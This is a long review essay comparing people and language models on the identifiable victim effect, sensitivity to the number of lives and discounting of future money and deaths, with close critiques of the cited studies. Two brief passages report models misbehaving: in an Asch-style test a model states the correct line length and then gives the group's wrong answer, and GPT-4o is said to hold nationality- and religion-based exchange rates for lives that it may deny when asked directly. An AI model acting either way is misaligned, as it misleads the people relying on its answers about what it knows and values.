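How the models divided the money suggests a stronger preference than that. When asked to split $5 between Rokia, a general fund for the wider crisis and themselves, they gave Rokia $2.47 on average, gave the fund $1.28 and kept $1.31. In a similar choice, Kogut and Ritov's students split their money almost evenly and became less generous. The models gave away about $3.75 in total, more than either appeal received on its own.

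This is the study's best evidence that models favour a named child even when the prompt also presents the alternative, but it has two weaknesses. The three averages add up to $5.06, which is six cents too much. Raiyan attributes this to rounding, but rounding three numbers to the nearest cent cannot produce an error that large. Rokia also comes first in both the instructions and the answer form, and a model might give more to whichever cause it reads about first. Swapping the order would show whether it does.

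### Answering as a person would

The prompts in experiments 2 to 10 told the model that it was a participant in a behavioural economics study and should answer "as a person would". A model that follows this instruction imitates human behaviour. If it gives more to Rokia, it may be predicting what people do, or what textbooks report that they do. Nearly all the models could describe the identifiable victim effect when asked. A model that gives more to Rokia under this instruction might recommend something else to an official with an aid budget.

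*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) found that a sentence of this sort can greatly change a model's behaviour. Bose adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several people give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the participant answers. GPT-OSS-120B, which is also in Raiyan's pool, went along with the group in none of 120 trials when the prompt presented a routine task. It did so in 83 percent of trials when told that it was taking part in a replication of the Asch experiment. In some of those answers, the model stated the correct length and then gave the group's answer. Two Llama models hardly conformed under either prompt.

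Familiar wording may also matter. Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46 percent of trials that used the textbook lines when Bose named the experiment and described the model as warm and cooperative. It conformed in 4 percent of trials in a version of the same task that used invented symbols. The model seems to have been recalling a famous experiment more than responding to the group.

Raiyan's instruction is weaker than Bose's, since it does not name the effect. But the letter about Rokia is among the best-known texts in research on charitable giving, and the models' training data probably includes many summaries of the result. A new letter about an invented charity, presented without mentioning a study, would be a better test of how models behave in ordinary use.

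### Later models

Raiyan's study tested models from early 2026 or before, which newer ones have since superseded. No direct replication seems to have appeared. The closest later test is *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, October 2026), which includes some newer models, such as GPT-5.4. Fifteen models played 1,049 games in which one model tried to raise money from another that had won an imaginary $100. The fundraiser pleaded for one particular person in half the games and for a group in a humanitarian crisis in the other half.

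Appeals for one person raised 19.8 percent of the money and appeals for a group raised 22.0 percent (*d* = −0.07, 95 percent interval −0.19 to 0.05). The interval excludes both Raiyan's estimate of 0.223 and the human average of 0.10. Naming an individual also did not predict how much a fundraiser raised after Sadab and colleagues controlled for which models were playing and what else the messages contained.

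These results do not refute Raiyan's, because the games were poorly suited to detecting the effect, and Sadab and colleagues state that they were not testing for it. They told the models holding the money to keep as much as possible, and in 47 percent of games the holder gave nothing, regardless of who needed help. The two kinds of appeal also overlapped. The fundraisers wrote their own messages, and 44 percent of those written for a group named an individual, compared with 80 percent of those written for one person. Both models had to write out private reasoning before each message, which might have weakened a quick response to a name.

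An average near zero could also result from models leaning in opposite directions, as several of Raiyan's seemed to. Sadab and colleagues tested whether the models holding the money differed in their responses to the two kinds of appeal. Chance alone would produce differences as large as those they found about one time in twenty.

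## Do people and language models respond to the number of victims?

The case for the well covers depends on three lives being worth clearly more than one, but people often respond only weakly to differences in the number of lives.

The best-known evidence comes from a survey about birds. After the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill off Alaska, Exxon hired economists to examine contingent valuation, a survey method it expected officials to rely on when claiming damages. The method asks people what they would pay to protect something, even if they will never see or use it. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked shoppers at two malls about migrating waterfowl that die after landing in open ponds of waste oil. Different groups of shoppers read that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds died this way each year. On average, the groups would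 pay $80, $78 and $88 respectively for nets to cover the ponds.

If people value the birds at all, they should be willing to pay clearly more to save 200,000 than to save 2,000, though not a hundred times more, since few shoppers could afford $8,000. Perhaps people pictured one bird soaked in oil and named a sum that matched how they felt about it. Or perhaps they were paying for the satisfaction of supporting a good cause, which depends little on the cause's size.

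There are reasons to be careful with this result. Exxon stood to gain if such surveys looked unreliable, although Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, later wrote that the company did not influence the choice of topics or how the team ran the studies. The questionnaire also described the deaths as well under 1 percent, under 1 percent and about 2 percent of all the waterfowl, so shoppers who went by the percentages saw three small numbers.

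Defenders of contingent valuation reply that well-designed surveys often find sensitivity to scope. The economist Richard Carson, who worked on Alaska's own survey of the spill, reviewed the available tests in 1997 and found that in most of them people would pay more for a larger programme. But a survey passes such a test if the larger programme attracts a reliably larger sum, however small the increase. In Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler's British task, people clearly responded to the number of lives, but the sum they allocated to save thirty-two works out at only about £720 a life.

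The psychologist Christopher Olivola, in an article for the British Academy, suggests that people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have heard of. Most deadly events kill very few people, so a toll that rises from one to ten passes many remembered tolls, while one that rises from 10,001 to 10,010 passes almost none. The theory predicts that people will be very sensitive to differences between small tolls and hardly sensitive to differences between large ones. It also predicts that a medium-sized disaster will shock people more in a country unused to mass deaths, such as Britain, than in one where they are common.

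### The same lives in a larger crisis

Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, varied how many people were in danger. In one study, people rated a programme that would save 4,500 lives in a camp for Rwandan refugees as more beneficial when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. In another, people set the minimum number of lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000.

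Someone who cared only about the number of lives saved would have set the same minimum for both diseases, while someone who cared only about the share of victims saved would have raised it from 9,000 to 174,000. The median answers lie in between. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues call this pattern psychophysical numbing, by analogy with the senses, since a candle makes more difference to a dark room than to a bright one. Some of the answers about grants may have a more sensible explanation, because a funder might expect rival proposals for a common disease to save more people.

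Help can also shrink as the number of victims grows. *Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014) found that this decline may begin with the second victim. The researchers gave Swedish students the letter about Rokia, a similar letter about a nine-year-old boy called Moussa, or a letter about both children, and then tried larger groups of victims. The table shows the average donations in Swedish kronor. Students could give up to 70 kronor in the first three rows.

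| Study | Students | One child | Two children | Eight children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical money | 208 | 37.7 | 26.3 | – |
| Real money | 168 | 24.5 | 21.5 | – |
| Real money, every student saw all three sizes | 107 | 24.9 | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Hypothetical money, unrelated children | 131 (with next row) | 31.8 | 25.9 | 20.0 |
| Hypothetical money, children from one family | – | – | 32.9 | 32.1 |

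The drop is much smaller with real money, and in the second row it is statistically significant only in a one-sided test. The third row is more surprising because those students saw single children, pairs and groups of eight in turn, so they could easily have noticed that they were giving less when there were more children.

The drop disappeared when the children were siblings shown together in one photograph. Västfjäll and colleagues conclude that people can feel for a family much as they feel for one person. The groups were small, with about 26 students each. The students also thought the family of eight needed help more than the eight unrelated children did, which could explain part of the difference.

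Kogut and Ritov traced the preference for one child to distress, but Västfjäll and colleagues disagree. In the third study in the table, sensors on the students' faces recorded the most activity in the muscles used for smiling when the students saw one child, and this activity statistically accounted for the drop in donations as the groups grew. Activity in the muscles used for frowning did not fall with group size and did not predict donations.

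A fourth study, with 559 American students, was about causing deaths instead of preventing them. In the scenario, a train carrying toxic chemicals has derailed, and there are two ways to contain the danger. The first carries an even chance of 40 or 60 deaths, and the second an even chance of 150 deaths or none. About half the students chose the second. When its better outcome was the death of one named engineer instead of no deaths, 34 percent chose it, although its expected deaths rose only from 75 to 75.5. The figure was 33 percent with two named engineers and 40 percent with three.

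Västfjäll and colleagues think the students were unwilling to risk an identified person. But many of the students who read the first version said they liked the chance that nobody would die, and a single death removes that chance whether or not the victim has a name. A version with one unnamed victim would have distinguished between the two explanations.

### The number in need and the number helped

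The number of people in need in a crisis is different from the number of people a choice would help. Suppose that treating a sick child costs $5. A $5 gift saves one child whether ten children are ill in a village or three million are ill in a country, so the donor has no reason to give more in the second case. But if one charity can treat one child for $5 and another can treat eight for the same amount, a donor who is indifferent between them is ignoring seven more children whom the money could save.

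Scope insensitivity is about the number helped, so a clean test has to vary that number. The waterfowl survey did, because the nets would save every dying bird, and so did the British task. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues mostly varied the number in need, and their results show that this background number affects how people value the same help.

The donations in *Compassion Fade* are harder to classify. Twenty kronor buys the same amount of food whether it goes to Rokia alone or to Rokia and Moussa, so giving the same amount to two children as to one would have been reasonable. Giving less to two is harder to defend, unless the donor thinks half as much for each child is too little to matter. The students thought a gift to two children was slightly less likely to make a real difference, but this belief did not explain the drop in donations.

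The wells example also contains both numbers. A person might reject the covers because three is a small fraction of the 60,000 children near the wells, even if they would choose three lives over one in a direct comparison.

### Models as donors

In Raiyan's experiment 7, models read descriptions of 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 100,000 or 3,000,000 children in Mali who faced severe hunger, and decided how much of $5 to donate. Across 2,492 answers, the average donation fell from $3.29 for one child to $2.38 for three million. Half of the descriptions added a comparison to make the number easier to picture, such as that 100,000 children would fill a large football stadium. The comparisons raised donations somewhat at the two largest numbers but did not remove the decline.

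Raiyan argues that a rational donor would give in proportion to the number of victims, or at least give more as the number rises. But the model could answer only in whole dollars, and if it gave all $5 to three million children, a proportional gift to one child would be less than a thousandth of a cent. The model also had no reason to give more when there were more victims, because the prompt did not specify how many children the money would help, or make clear that it would reach the children described. According to the prompt, donations would relieve a food crisis in Southern Africa and Ethiopia, but Mali is in West Africa.

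A flat response would therefore have been sensible, and experiment 7 cannot show that models are insensitive to the number of lives they could save. But the models gave less, and that needs explaining. The most similar findings in people are the falling donations in *Compassion Fade* and the refugee camp study.

Identification may explain some of the fall. Raiyan's example of a one-victim description has a child "named Amara, aged 6", while the example with more victims gives no names or ages. Going from one victim to ten therefore also meant going from an identified child to unidentified ones. Raiyan reports that donations fell roughly in line with each tenfold increase, so the missing name probably does not explain the whole fall. But it is unclear how much of it is due to the number alone.

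Experiment 8 gives a better idea of how models respond to the number of victims, because it includes a single child without a name. Models gave eight unnamed children 20 cents less than that child. When the descriptions included full life stories, the gap shrank to less than a cent, which Raiyan calls "perfect quantity neglect". But the prompt did not give the cost of treatment. If each child costs the same to treat, a given donation does about as much good in either case, so a careful donor would give equally. If treating all eight costs the same as treating one, the group should have received more.

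In experiment 7, Llama 3 70B donated less as the number of victims rose, and that number accounted for a third of the variation in its donations. It accounted for none of the variation in the donations of Granite 3.3 8B and Qwen3 235B, which Raiyan describes as completely neglecting scale. For a donor with a fixed gift, ignoring the number of victims is closer to the right answer than giving less as it rises.

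### Models choosing who lives

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, gave nine kinds of dilemma to six vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. In each dilemma, acting saves some people and sacrifices others. In the trolley problem, for example, diverting a runaway trolley saves the people on one track and kills someone on another. The researchers varied the ratio of lives saved to lives lost from 1:10 to 10:1 in seven steps and kept the characters' other features the same.

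When the dilemmas were in text, most of the models responded clearly to the numbers. Llama 3.2 90B chose to act about 10 percent of the time when acting would save one person and kill ten, and about 60 percent of the time when it would save ten and kill one. Many people think it wrong to kill one person to save several, and a model that had learned this rule could fall short of 100 percent even if it counted every life equally. The rise from 10 to 60 percent is therefore better evidence about the model's sensitivity to numbers than the 60 percent figure alone.

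Models often responded less to the number of victims when the same dilemma was presented as a video-game-style picture that included the written description. With pictures, Llama 3.2 90B acted between 30 and 35 percent of the time at every ratio. An older model, LLaVA 1.6 34B, acted about 10 percent of the time with text and nearly always with pictures, regardless of how many people would die.

Yang and colleagues also had the models caption each picture, copy out the text inside it, and then decide from what they had written. The results were close to those for plain text, so the extra detail in the scene was not the cause. The researchers suggest that images trigger something like a quick intuition, which bypasses the more careful reasoning that models do with text.

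A simpler possibility is that the models read text less reliably when it is part of a picture. Yang and colleagues checked that the models could copy out the text with more than 95 percent similarity, but a copy with a wrong digit can still pass that check, and a model that can copy a number may still fail to use it. Testing the models with pictures of the text on a blank background would help show whether the scene itself was distracting them. Qwen3-VL 32B was more consistent between text and pictures than the 8B version, so the problem may be smaller in larger models.

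With text, most of these models responded to the number of people they could save. But the numbers were small, and Olivola's theory predicts that people are most sensitive to numbers in that range. The study doesn't show how the same models would compare 10,000 lives with 100,000.

### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure how much value models place on a wide range of outcomes, including different numbers of lives. They show a model two outcomes, A and B, and ask it to answer with only the letter of the state of the world it would prefer. They present each pair in both orders, because some models always choose the same letter when they have no preference. They ask about ten times in each order, and use the share of answers for each outcome to estimate the probability that the model prefers it.

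They then look for a set of utilities, numbers that represent how much the model values each outcome, that best reproduces these probabilities. Their method comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that the utility of an outcome varies from one answer to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

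where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a certain point. If the two averages are equal, the probability is 50 percent. If they differ by exactly the amount under the fraction line, it is 84 percent. Comparing every pair of outcomes would take too many questions, so a program concentrates on pairs whose utilities seem close.

For the exchange rates, each outcome is a quantity of something, such as a number of lives from a particular country. After estimating a utility for each quantity, Mazeika and colleagues fit a curve for each country *X*:

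U_X(*N*) = a_X ln(*N*) + b_X

Here *N* is the number of lives and ln is the natural logarithm. The slope a_X measures how quickly utility rises with the number, and b_X is the utility of one life, because the logarithm of one is zero. The exchange rate is the number of lives from one country that has the same utility as a given number from another. If the curves for *X* and *Y* have the same slope *a*, one life from *Y* is worth

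*N* = e^((b_Y − b_X) / *a*)

lives from *X*. If the slopes differ, the rate depends on how many lives are at stake.

For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the calculated exchange rate was about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly. Other researchers dispute whether the rates reflect a stable preference.

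Using a logarithm means assuming that each additional life adds less utility than the one before. Saving two people instead of one adds as much utility as saving 2,000 instead of 1,000. The eleventh life adds about 14 percent as much as the second, and the 101st about 1.4 percent. These percentages are the same whatever the slope, so every model the curve describes is insensitive to scope by construction. Philosophers disagree about whether additional lives should count for less, but few would defend a decline this steep.

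The assumption also affects the exchange rates. Suppose a model assigns one Japanese life a utility 0.5 higher than that of one American life. A Japanese life is then worth about 1.6 American lives if the slope is 1, and about 12 if the slope is 0.2. A weaker response to numbers makes the exchange rates more extreme because more lives are needed to offset the same difference in preference. A rate of ten to one could therefore come from a strong preference between nationalities or from a weak response to numbers.

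Mazeika and colleagues first estimated the utility of each quantity without assuming any shape for the curve. A logarithm then fitted these estimates very closely in the examples they plot, which concern amounts of wellbeing for different individuals. But when they calculated exchange rates, they left out any person or group that the logarithm fitted badly.

Newer models also seem to respond to the number of victims, though weakly. For Qwen3.5 9B, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a utility of 2.27 for saving two humans, 2.91 for saving sixty humans, and 1.95 for saving sixty orca whales. In a comparison of religions, the three outcomes with the highest utilities each save 1,000 people and the three with the lowest each save one, so the number mattered more than the religion.

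A logarithmic curve could also result from mistakes in comparing numbers. Thurstone's method estimates the distance between two outcomes from how consistently the model chooses one over the other. Suppose a model follows a rule of saving more people but makes mistakes when the numbers are proportionally close, so that it confuses 1,000 with 1,100 as often as 10 with 11. The method could then produce a logarithmic curve that reflects how well the model distinguishes numbers, even though its rule gives every life equal weight.

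Gambles could help to tell the two apart. If a model's utilities for lives are logarithmic, it should be indifferent between saving ten people for certain and an even chance of saving one or a hundred. A model that counts lives equally would take the gamble, which saves 50.5 people on average. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities for gambles were closer to the average utility of the possible results, but they did not use gambles to check the logarithmic curve for lives.

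The shape of the response may also depend on how researchers ask. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked nine instruction-tuned models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. When each prompt contained only one amount, the ratings rose slowly, roughly in proportion to the amount raised to a power between 0.01 and 0.37. At a power of 0.2, doubling the money raises the rating by 15 percent. When two models rated all the amounts in a single prompt, the power rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, so doubling the money nearly doubled the rating. In a separate task, five of the nine models chose a gamble over a sure amount at least 94 percent of the time when the gamble was worth more on average.

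These were small sums of money, and models may treat lives differently. But the results suggest that a logarithmic curve is not a neutral starting point, since the same model can appear to respond to size hardly at all or almost in proportion. They may also help explain why Raiyan's models and those of Yang and colleagues seem so different. Each prompt in experiment 7 contained a single number of victims, with nothing to compare it to, while each dilemma contained both the number who would live and the number who would die. To test this with lives, researchers could ask a model how much public money it would spend to save 1, 10 or 100 people, first in separate prompts and then in one.

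## Do people and language models discount the future?

Someone who values three lives three times as much as one could still choose the trapped child over the well covers if they gave later deaths much less weight. A discount function gives the weight of an outcome at each delay.

### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

Exponential discounting, the standard model in economics, uses the same yearly rate at every delay, so each extra year reduces the value by the same proportion. At 5 percent a year, a dollar due in ten years is worth 61 cents today.

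Hyperbolic discounting usually describes people's choices better. It gives a sum of money *A*, due after a delay *D*, a value today of

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here *k* measures impatience, and psychologists usually count the delay *D* in days. In a study of heroin users, the control group's answers to a questionnaire gave a *k* of 0.013. At that rate, $100 due in 180 days is worth 100 / 3.34, or about $30, today. Several language models have scored 0.0016 on the same questionnaire, which makes the $100 worth 100 / 1.288, or about $78.

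The models are patient only compared with those people. Someone who values $78 today as much as $100 in 180 days needs a return of about 67 percent a year to be willing to wait.

A hyperbolic discounter's discount rate falls as the delay grows, which can reverse a choice. With a *k* of 0.013, a person would take $50 today over $100 in 180 days. If both payments are delayed by a year, the $50 is worth about $8.70 today and the $100 about $12.40, so the person prefers the $100. Once the year has passed, they will want the $50 again. A council that discounted in this way might resolve to buy well covers next year, then spend the money on something more immediate. An exponential discounter would never reverse the choice, because the extra year shrinks both sums by the same proportion.

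### Lives now or lives later

Choices about money do not show how people weigh lives, so researchers have asked about lives directly. In the best-known study, *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994) surveyed more than 2,500 American households in 1990 and 1991. In one version of their question, pollution will kill 100 people this year and 200 people in 25 years. Two programmes cost the same, and the government can afford only one. The first would save the 100 people now, and the second would save the 200 later.

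About 68 percent of those who heard this version chose to save the 100. The researchers varied the numbers and dates to estimate how many future lives the median respondent would treat as equal to one life today.

| Delay | Future lives equal to one today | Approximate yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 17% |
| 25 years | 6 | 7% |
| 100 years | 44 | Under 4% |

The discount rate falls as the delay grows, as it does for money. If a hyperbola is fitted to the answers for 5 and 25 years, three deaths spread evenly over thirty years weigh slightly less than one death today. The median respondent would then narrowly choose the trapped child over the wells, even if they had no special feeling for identified victims and weighed deaths in proportion to their number.

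But respondents disagreed widely. Given a choice between saving 100 people now and 4,000 people in 25 years, 38 percent chose the 100. When the alternative was 7,000 people in 100 years, 47 percent did. About 10 percent preferred the later programme even when it saved fewer people.

Over a third of Americans appeared to value one person today above forty people in 25 years, but some of them may have rejected the terms of the question. In the surveys about delays of 25 and 50 years, Cropper and colleagues asked people who always chose the present for their reasons. About 31 percent said that technological progress would provide ways to save the future victims, and 15 percent said that the future was uncertain. Both reasons express doubt that the later programme would make the promised difference, rather than giving a future death less weight. Another 32 percent said that one should live day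 by day, which is closer to pure time preference. About 7 percent said that the life they saved might be their own or a relative's, a reason close to the title of Schelling's essay.

Parents' answers also suggest some self-interest. *Discounting Human Lives*, a summary of the surveys by the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, reports that people with children under 18 at home had higher discount rates for delays of 25 years or more, but not for delays of 5 or 10 years. Their children would still be young in five years but adults in 25. Older people also discounted more steeply. Income and education made no difference.

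### How the question changes the answer

Frederick (2003), in *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, gave 401 people different versions of a survey about present and future lives. The apparent discount rate depended heavily on the version, and in many versions respondents showed no preference for the current generation. Frederick's explanation is that each way of asking brings some considerations, such as uncertainty, to mind and suppresses others.

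Someone choosing between two government programmes may wonder whether one with results due in 2090 will survive the next budget. The same person might answer differently if asked whether a death in 2090 is as bad as a death this year, since that question involves no programme that could fail. The figures from Cropper and colleagues therefore probably overstate pure time preference. They may still be a fair guide to how the public would respond to a real programme, because real programmes are uncertain.

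In *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) ran five studies with 3,876 Americans on how far into the future moral concern should reach. The title refers to a principle of the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) Confederacy that people should consider how their decisions will affect the seventh generation to come. The researchers defined a generation as everyone born within a 25-year period.

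In one study, participants said how many future generations people should have in mind when making collective decisions. Most participants cared less about people further in the future, and their answers averaged about nine generations, or 225 years. The rest, about a fifth of the sample, cared almost equally about near and distant generations, and their answers averaged nineteen. For government decisions, the two groups averaged about eight and fourteen generations. A few very large answers probably raised these averages, since the standard deviation in the first group was 17 generations. The question also began by telling participants that most people share a duty to protect the world for future generations.

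People can have a future generation in mind without giving up anything for it, and while giving it very little weight. That may be why these answers seem much more generous than those of Cropper's respondents, who wanted 44 lives saved in 100 years, only four generations away, for each life saved today. When Law and colleagues gave participants 100 points of moral concern to divide among present and future generations, more than half went to the present one. When participants could give every generation as much concern as they liked, most gave a noticeable amount to the next seven and little to any after that.

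The horizon was also easy to change. Some participants imagined clearing up broken glass on a hiking trail and then reflected on arguments that future people matter whenever they live. Their concern reached about 1,000 years ahead, compared with 250 years for those who did not do the exercise. Some may have given the answer that the arguments suggested. Even so, people are unlikely to be applying a fixed discount rate if a few minutes of reflection can extend their concern by about 750 years.

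### How patient are models with money?

Most tests of discounting in language models involve only money. In an early test from February 2025, Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different sum, from $500 to $30,000, after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that the model treated as equal to $1,000 now. If that sum is $1,250 for a delay of one year, money a year away has a weight of 0.8. The weights for all the delays form a discount curve.

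GPT-4o's discount curve was very close to a hyperbola and far from an exponential. Among several models, a hyperbola fitted the larger ones better than the smaller ones. Because a hyperbola falls slowly at long delays, Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the larger models "place considerable weight on future value".

This conclusion does not follow from the curve's shape alone, because it also depends on how steep the curve is. On a hyperbola with a *k* of 0.013, $100 due in five years is worth about $4, while on an exponential curve at 5 percent a year it is worth about $78. The researchers also left out of the main analysis any model whose answers did not produce a consistent curve, so the result describes only models that behave as if they have a discount function.

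In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) measured how steeply models discount the future. They gave models the questionnaire from the heroin study, which has 27 choices such as $31 today or $85 in seven days. Each choice has a value of *k* at which the two options are equally good. For $31 or $85, that value is (85/31 − 1) / 7, or about 0.25, so anyone with a lower *k* should prefer to wait. The answers to all 27 choices together give an estimate of *k*.

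Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had a discount rate of 0.0025. The larger Qwen3-8B, a Claude model and a Gemini model all had a rate of 0.0016. They could easily tie because the 27 fixed questions allow only a limited number of scores. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report that models' discount rates are three to eight times lower than the human rate of 0.013. But the threefold figure comes from Qwen3-4B when they told it to answer as a heroin user. Without that instruction, the rates were five to eight times lower.

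The researchers then measured the two Qwen models another way. They kept each question's immediate sum and delay but changed the later sum, up to twenty times the immediate sum, until the model switched its choice. A dash in the table means they did not report a questionnaire score for that condition.

| Model | *k* from the questionnaire | Median *k* from switching points | Questions with a switching point |
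|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 0.018 | 26 of 27 |
| Qwen3-4B with chain of thought | – | 0.037 | 10 of 27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 0.057 | 8 of 27 |
| Qwen3-8B with chain of thought | – | 0.046 | 12 of 27 |

Every median in the third column is higher than the human figure. Qwen3-8B was eight times as patient as the control group by one method and about a quarter as patient by the other. The second method is not clearly better, because its medians exclude questions on which the model never switched, and Qwen3-8B never switched on most of the questions.

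Some answers make it doubtful that the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, has a discount rate at all. When it wrote a chain of thought, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, because it could use the money immediately. In the role of a heroin user, it chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but not over $925. Its written reasoning was almost the same both times and supported taking the $47.

### Longer waits for less money

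A basic requirement of discounting is that a longer wait should call for a larger reward. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested for this in January 2026 with choices such as $11 today or $25 in seven days. They estimated how the probability of choosing the later sum depends on the delay *d* in days and the premium *r*, which is the extra money as a share of the earlier sum:

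P(later) = σ(b₀ + b_d d + b_p r)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A normal discounter has a negative b_d, because delay makes the later sum less attractive, and a positive b_p, because extra money makes it more attractive. For a hyperbolic discounter who could have the smaller sum today, the two options are equally attractive when *r* = *kd*. To wait 180 days, such a discounter needs a premium of 234 percent if *k* is 0.013 and 29 percent if *k* is 0.0016.

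Most of the models did not fit this pattern. For Qwen3-4B with reasoning on, the fitted curve implied a smaller premium for longer delays, so that waiting six months would require less extra money than waiting a week. Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception, and its premium rose with the length of the delay, with or without reasoning.

The choice of questions may explain part of this odd result. In one of the two sets that Tak and colleagues used, the later payment was always at least 17 percent larger and never more than six weeks away. A model with a *k* of 0.0016 would wait six weeks for a premium of only 7 percent, so it would choose the later sum every time. Its answers would not show how delay affects its choices, and a few erratic ones could tilt the fitted curve in either direction. With this set, it could be hard to distinguish a model that barely discounts the future from one that answers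 inconsistently.

### Can a user make a model more patient?

An assistant might not need its own discount rate if it could adopt the user's. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) told twelve models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. They then gave each model eight choices between a smaller sum soon and 20 cents later, and told it to reply with only the number of the first choice in which it would wait.

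DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, which can both reason before they answer, were much more patient under the first instruction than under the second. They also chose later payments when told to act as a finance minister and earlier ones when told to imagine a national disaster. The other ten models changed much less, and GPT-4o tended to change in the wrong direction. Some models, including Grok-3, gave the same answer every time, while others answered almost at random.

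The task was hard for models that cannot reason before answering, because they had to compare eight pairs of payments and give the number of the pair at which they would switch, without writing anything down. Failing it is weak evidence that a model would ignore a user who said they were saving for retirement. The sums were also tiny, and people discount small sums more steeply than large ones. Rios-Sialer and colleagues made a model more or less patient by directly altering its internal activity.

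Mazyaki and colleagues also told the models that they were people living in Iran, the United States or Europe, but this made no clear difference. In October 2026, *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) found large differences between countries, which seems to conflict with this result. Five recent models were asked whether a user should accept a payment, between $1 and $25, for a 60-minute delay to an appointment. Only the user's country changed. On average, the models accepted $12.20 for users in Europe and $7.50 for users in Africa. The gap was proportionally larger for some models, such as GLM-5.2, which accepted $6.30 for users in Europe and $1.10 for users in Africa.

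However, the two studies measure different things. Somebody who waits an hour for an appointment loses that hour, and even a perfectly patient person might want payment for it. In a discounting question, people can do as they like while they wait for the money. He and colleagues found that average income explained more than 80 percent of the variation between countries for two of the models, while patience scores from human surveys explained less than 30 percent for any model. The models seem to have been estimating what an hour of the user's time is worth, which depends on wages.

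### Why the tests disagree

Differences in the models' size and age cannot fully explain the conflicting results, because some models were tested more than once. Qwen3-4B was patient on the questionnaire, impatient in the search for switching points, and apparently favored longer waits in the test by Tak and colleagues. Mazyaki and colleagues could not make it much more or less patient by instruction. The studies may have used different settings or versions of the model, but the questionnaire and switching-point results both came from Rios-Sialer and colleagues.

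The differences between the questions explain more of the disagreement. A questionnaire with fixed sums shows whether a model's discount rate is above or below each of 27 thresholds, while a search for the point where the model switches its choice leads to extreme offers that rarely appear in ordinary text. A model that has learned to choose the sensible-looking option in a familiar psychological test could do well on the questionnaire and badly on the search. How the studies handled inconsistent answers also matters. Mazeika and colleagues excluded the models that gave them, whereas Tak and colleagues fitted a curve to every model's answers and reported the strange results.

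Larger models do better on a related test. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Some versions set a deadline of one to five years, which only the smaller sum could meet. A version of Qwen3-4B chose the larger sum about half the time, depending mostly on which option came first. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 always chose the sum that could arrive in time. The test measures understanding rather than patience, but a model's discount rate means little if the model fails it. The search for switching points, which produced the most erratic results, used only the two small Qwen models.

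The best evidence that the large models are patient is one questionnaire on which Claude and Gemini scored well below a human control group. It is reasonable to expect such models to wait weeks or months for modest sums. How steeply they discount money over years is still unclear.

### From money to deaths

A model's discount rate for money, even if precise, would not show how the model weighs deaths. Frederick (2006), in *Valuing future life and future lives*, draws two distinctions that explain why. One is between pure time preference and valuing a later outcome less because it will do less good. The other is between discounting one's own future and discounting other people's.

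Someone who takes $50 today because the rent is due is making a choice about their own future, and the money will do less good if it arrives after the eviction. Neither point applies to the wells, where the person is choosing for others and a child who falls into one in twenty years loses as much as a child who falls in today.

A model has even less reason to treat money as people do, since it has no rent to pay and will never receive the $100. Its answers may instead come from what it has read about personal finance. When Qwen3-4B chose money today, its explanations mentioned liquidity, inflation and opportunity cost, even when the delay was only a week. A model that chooses to wait may likewise be repeating advice to save. Neither kind of advice bears on whether a death in 2050 is as bad as a death now.

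There is some evidence, at least for people, that patience with money is related to how they weigh lives. In the national survey by Cropper and colleagues, respondents also chose between $10,000 now and a larger sum in five or ten years. For five years, the median discount rate was 20 percent a year for money and about 17 percent for lives. People who discounted money steeply also tended to discount lives steeply, which Resources for the Future suggests may reflect a general orientation towards the present. A simpler possibility is that some people chose the immediate option in both parts of the interview without much thought, in which case the connection may not be real.

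That would not justify applying a discount rate for small sums over a few months to lives over decades. If the human *k* of 0.013 held at every delay, one life today would equal about 120 lives in 25 years, but the median respondent asked for 6. The same *k* is also too high for larger sums of money over several years. At that rate, people would want about $247,000 in five years instead of $10,000 now, while the survey implies they would accept about $27,000.

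The same calculation gives an absurd result for models. With a *k* of 0.0016, one life today would equal about 59 lives in 100 years, compared with 44 for Cropper's respondents. A model that is far more patient than people about small sums of money would seem to give less weight than they do to deaths a century away. The calculation shows only that the money questionnaire cannot be used to measure how lives are discounted.

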